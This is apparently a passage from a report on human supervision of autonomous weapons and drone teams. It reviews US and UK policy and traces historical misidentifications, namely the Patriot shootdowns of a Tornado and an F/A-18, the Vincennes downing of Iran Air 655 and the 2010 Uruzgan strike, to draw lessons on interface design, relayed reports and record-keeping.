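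The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Training and doctrine must enable operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

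The weapon itself must pass tests showing that it is robust enough to limit the likelihood and effects of failures. The Congressional Research Service notes that it must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The operators should be retested then too, because an update to the classifier may change how many errors they catch even if the display looks the same.

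The directive sets no measure of awareness, no acceptable miss rate and no limit on the number of vehicles per person. An interface that is readily understandable with one drone in a classroom may confuse the same operator with twelve in combat. A programme could make "readily understandable" testable by requiring trained operators, supervising the full number of vehicles, to state correctly what the machines have recorded and to catch a set share of planted errors.

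The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover drone 4 if the drone only watched the road and passed its "launcher" label to a unit that fired. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system, which would bring such a label within the rules.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a fast revision could compress testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement, and asked what the department would do to reduce that risk (Gallego, 2026).

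The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those records would supply the second answer key for a planted-error test. The monitoring requirement sets no standard for how well the operator must understand the data.

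The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated.

The 2022 AI policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are armed. One of its five principles requires the relevant people to appropriately understand these systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means to do so. A "launcher" label from an unarmed drone is such an output, so the British principle covers a case that the American directive leaves out. The principle doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate or how to measure it, and a buyer in either country still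 has to write the pass mark into the contract.

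## Tracing a misidentification to its cause

Unlike testers who plant an error, investigators of a real misidentification know only the outcome and have to work out where the error entered the system. They may look no further than the last human decision, which is a tempting place to start because somebody pressed a button or failed to. They may then recommend more training for an operator who correctly read a wrong display.

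### Six questions in order

It is safer to start with ground truth and work forwards. Suppose drone 4's "launcher" label reached another unit, which destroyed the truck. Investigators could ask six questions:

| Question | Where to find the answer | The truck |
|---|---|---|
| What was there? | Wreckage, witnesses, other sensors | A truck carrying pipes |
| What did the sensors record? | Stored video, with time and viewing angle | A long covered load, from the front |
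| What did the machine conclude? | The drone's world model at that moment | Launcher, 85% |
| What did the display show? | Screen recording | "Launcher", reported by three units |
| What did the operator believe? | Radio calls, actions, gaze records, interview | Three drones had confirmed a launcher |
| What time and authority did the operator have? | Orders, settings, log of other requests | 40 seconds, with five other requests waiting |

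The first wrong answer shows where the error entered, and the later answers show who could still have caught it. Here the video was accurate and the classifier made the error. The display did not show that all three reports came from one camera, and the operator had no time to find out.

The operator's belief is the hardest of these to establish, because people's memories change once they learn what happened. Investigators should interview the operator early, but rely on recordings wherever they can.

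### The Tornado and the silent transponder

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) answers most of the six questions.

The Tornado was descending to its base at the published speed and height. The Patriot's radar tracked it, and the battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The software then classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that they also fitted a jet descending to land.

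The crew's display showed a missile flying straight at them. The rules let them fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide. That is longer than the 15 seconds Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give for a veto in combat, but the crew had little to check the display against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

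Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had no reason to expect that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that they had complied with the rules, and named those rules as a contributory factor.

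The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have disabled both modes.

A missing transponder reply was weak evidence of an enemy in that airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If transponders had failed on 1% of those flights, about 410 friendly flights would have given no reply. The board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

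### The F/A-18 and the order that meant "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' work with the system, reports that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This prevented any missile from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

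Less than two weeks after the first shootdown, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

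In this accident, the system's picture of the airspace was wrong, and so was the director's understanding of the system. Hawley could not say whether the director didn't know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure. A working transponder on the F/A-18 probably wouldn't have helped, because the software was attacking a different track.

The standby procedure was meant to add a human decision, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The same thing could happen if an operator paused a team of six drones while one had an attack pending, then resumed them all to change their routes. Resuming them would also release the attack. Before the operator confirms, the interface should list what each drone will do on resuming.

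The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. The board thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war.

He is also less hopeful about the remedy, because people are poor at monitoring a system for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. He calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The Army added oversight and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but he reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

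Removing the battery's authority to fire can leave it unable to respond in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its specific permission for every Patriot launch. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get permission, and that luckily no more missiles came.

### The airliner that was climbing

The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's tapes had recorded the airliner correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared those tapes with what the crew remembered.

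| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Descending |
| 15 | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories probably came from after the missile hit. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the hit. But that can't explain everything, because 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the captain began to hear that the aircraft was descending.

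The ship's identification supervisor had first misidentified the airliner. As it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, the supervisor selected its track for almost 90 seconds. The device that displayed IFF replies did not follow a selected track, so it stayed set to receive replies from near the airport while the airliner flew on. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor reported a possible F-14. The ship's main computer never linked that reply to the airliner.

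The Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's civilian-type code and steady climb, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that it could not identify types of aircraft. The crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct data. The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' description of the crew as overriding a system that had correctly identified the airliner.

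The display made the climb easy to miss. Altitude appeared as a number on small readouts at individual consoles, while the large screens in front of the captain could not show it in real time. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of altitude change.

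The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and left the air picture to his air-warfare officer, who relied on another man's increasingly loud reports instead of checking the readout in front of him. One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

Investigators never determined why anyone reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously makes the data fit that expectation. Investigators also thought that an operator might have confused the columns for range and altitude, or read out falling ranges that others took for altitudes.

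*Machine Failing* describes a later theory that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who looked up 4474 would then have seen the wrong aircraft. The inquiry concluded that no crossover of tracks had occurred, but its timeline records that an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. This shows that the number could mislead someone, but not that it caused the reports of a descent.

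These explanations point to different remedies, such as stress training, a clearer readout or an alert when a track number changes. When the cause is uncertain, a remedy that works under every explanation is a good choice. For example, a climb arrow beside the airliner's symbol on the large screen would have contradicted the false reports whatever had caused them.

It might still not have saved the airliner. The captain had known of the aircraft for just under four minutes, and it was flying towards him without answering warnings. Once it came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was probably not decisive. The captain's superior had agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link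 and relied on the ship's own report.

A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. It was therefore possible to reach the right judgment from the data, though the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for it.

### The children in the Uruzgan video

On 21 February 2010, US forces attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Army Kiowa helicopter carried out the attack after the crew of a remotely piloted Predator had watched the vehicles. The official accounts describe no software that classified the vehicles, so the third question here is what each person concluded and passed on.

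The commander of a Special Forces team was seven miles from the vehicles and could not see them. He depended on the Predator's crew at an air base near Las Vegas, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains. He believed the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank his force, but they carried more than 30 civilians.

Image analysts were also watching the video and sent the crew typed messages. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that quotes the investigation file, traces what happened to one of these messages. At 05:38 the analysts reported two children beside one of the vehicles. A member of the crew said he hadn't seen two children. The pilot then told the controller with the ground force that the analysts were reporting a "possible rifle" and "two possible children".

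The pilot later told investigators that the crew added "possible" when an analyst reported something the crew wasn't sure of. The habit was reasonable, but the controller could not tell that the doubt was the crew's and not the analysts'. A relayed report should keep the original words and state the relayer's doubt separately, as in "Analysts report two children; crew has not seen them."

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) states that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It adds that command posts failed to analyse the situation or give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. A US Air Force statement (2010) also attributed failures to ground units, operations centres and the drone crew.

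The commander let the situation develop for several hours, so he had far more time than the crews of the Patriot or the *Vincennes*. The extra time could help only if contrary evidence reached him. Suppose a sighting must pass from analyst to drone crew to controller to commander, and each of the three handoffs keeps it intact 80% of the time. Only about half of sightings would reach the commander intact (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Adding viewers doesn't help much if all their reports go through the same crew.

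General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, ordered standard terminology, harder training scenarios and training for command posts. He also asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft. These measures address how information is relayed and analyzed, but a commander would benefit most from receiving the analysts' message and the image directly.

### Matching the remedy to the break

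| Case | Where the chain broke | Remedy that fits | Remedy that would have missed the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The software classified a jet as a missile | Narrower criteria, a cockpit warning of IFF failure, a data link to headquarters | A clearer symbol, which would have shown the same error |
| F/A-18 | The software created a false track, and the director misunderstood the firing mode | Cross-checks between radars, and a separate command to fire | A better transponder on the aircraft |
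| *Vincennes* | People misreported correct data | Altitude trend on the main screen, and a check of spoken reports against it | A more accurate radar |
| Uruzgan | Contrary signs did not reach the commander intact | Original messages and images sent to the person deciding | More cameras or more viewers |

A remedy for one misidentification can contribute to another. Training crews to trust the machine might have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the machine's data were right, but similar training contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

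### Hindsight and blaming the operator

When the first results of the *Vincennes* inquiry leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry blamed the sailors for misreading the radar data. The final report likewise found that Aegis had worked as designed, but this shows only that the system met its specification, which did not include an altitude trend on the large screens. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the report and none to RCA.

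*Machine Failing* may give design too much weight, because it argues throughout that accidents begin in software development and because Jaffe was recalling events from decades earlier. The official review also addressed design. Crowe recommended better displays, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify them and that operators would undergo psychological testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

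The reviewers disagreed about whether to blame the air-warfare officer. Crist issued a letter of censure because a quick look at the readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report in battle, and Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. Checking one report looks easy in hindsight because everyone then knows which of the many reports was wrong.

The same problem arose in the F/A-18 case. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

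Evidence from before an accident helps guard against hindsight bias. Government auditors had gathered their criticisms of Aegis testing by March 1988, four months before the shootdown. Hawley warned in 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Such warnings can still mislead, because people tend to remember the ones that came true.

Investigators can also replay the recorded displays to crews who don't know the outcome, mixing in recordings of real attacks so that nobody expects a false alarm. If seven crews out of ten fire at the friendly aircraft, replacing the original crew would achieve little. If only one does, it makes sense to examine how the original crew differed, including in their training, fatigue and other tasks.

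Operators can still be at fault. In the Uruzgan case, the investigation criticised the drone crew's reporting, but McChrystal also held leaders in the organisation responsible. He reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and gave two junior officers a lesser admonishment.

### What carries over to a drone team

None of these cases involved one person supervising a team of autonomous vehicles. The Patriot comes closest, because its crews supervised software that could classify and attack targets, but each battery had several people and stayed in one place. The *Vincennes* had a full combat team, and at Uruzgan many people watched video from one remotely piloted aircraft. So the cases can't show how many drones one operator can follow or how often such an operator would make these mistakes.

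These errors can arise in the same ways with drones. An operator can misunderstand a firing mode, look up an old track number or receive a report that has lost its original wording. With a team of drones, investigators also have to establish what assessment each drone had produced, when it received each report and from which drone. They need to know what else the operator had to do for the other drones at the time, because an operator who nominally had a minute to respond may have had only five seconds.

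Tracing a misidentification to its cause requires good records. The *Vincennes* tapes preserved the operators' button presses and the information available on their consoles, and investigators used them to discover that the reports of a descent were false. For the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes. A drone programme should record changes to each drone's world model, messages with their original times and sources, software versions, firing settings and the operator's screen. Each drone should send the short entries to the ground station as it records them, in case the enemy shoots it down.

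The recording should run on uneventful days too, so that investigators can see whether other operators also accept such labels without opening the video.
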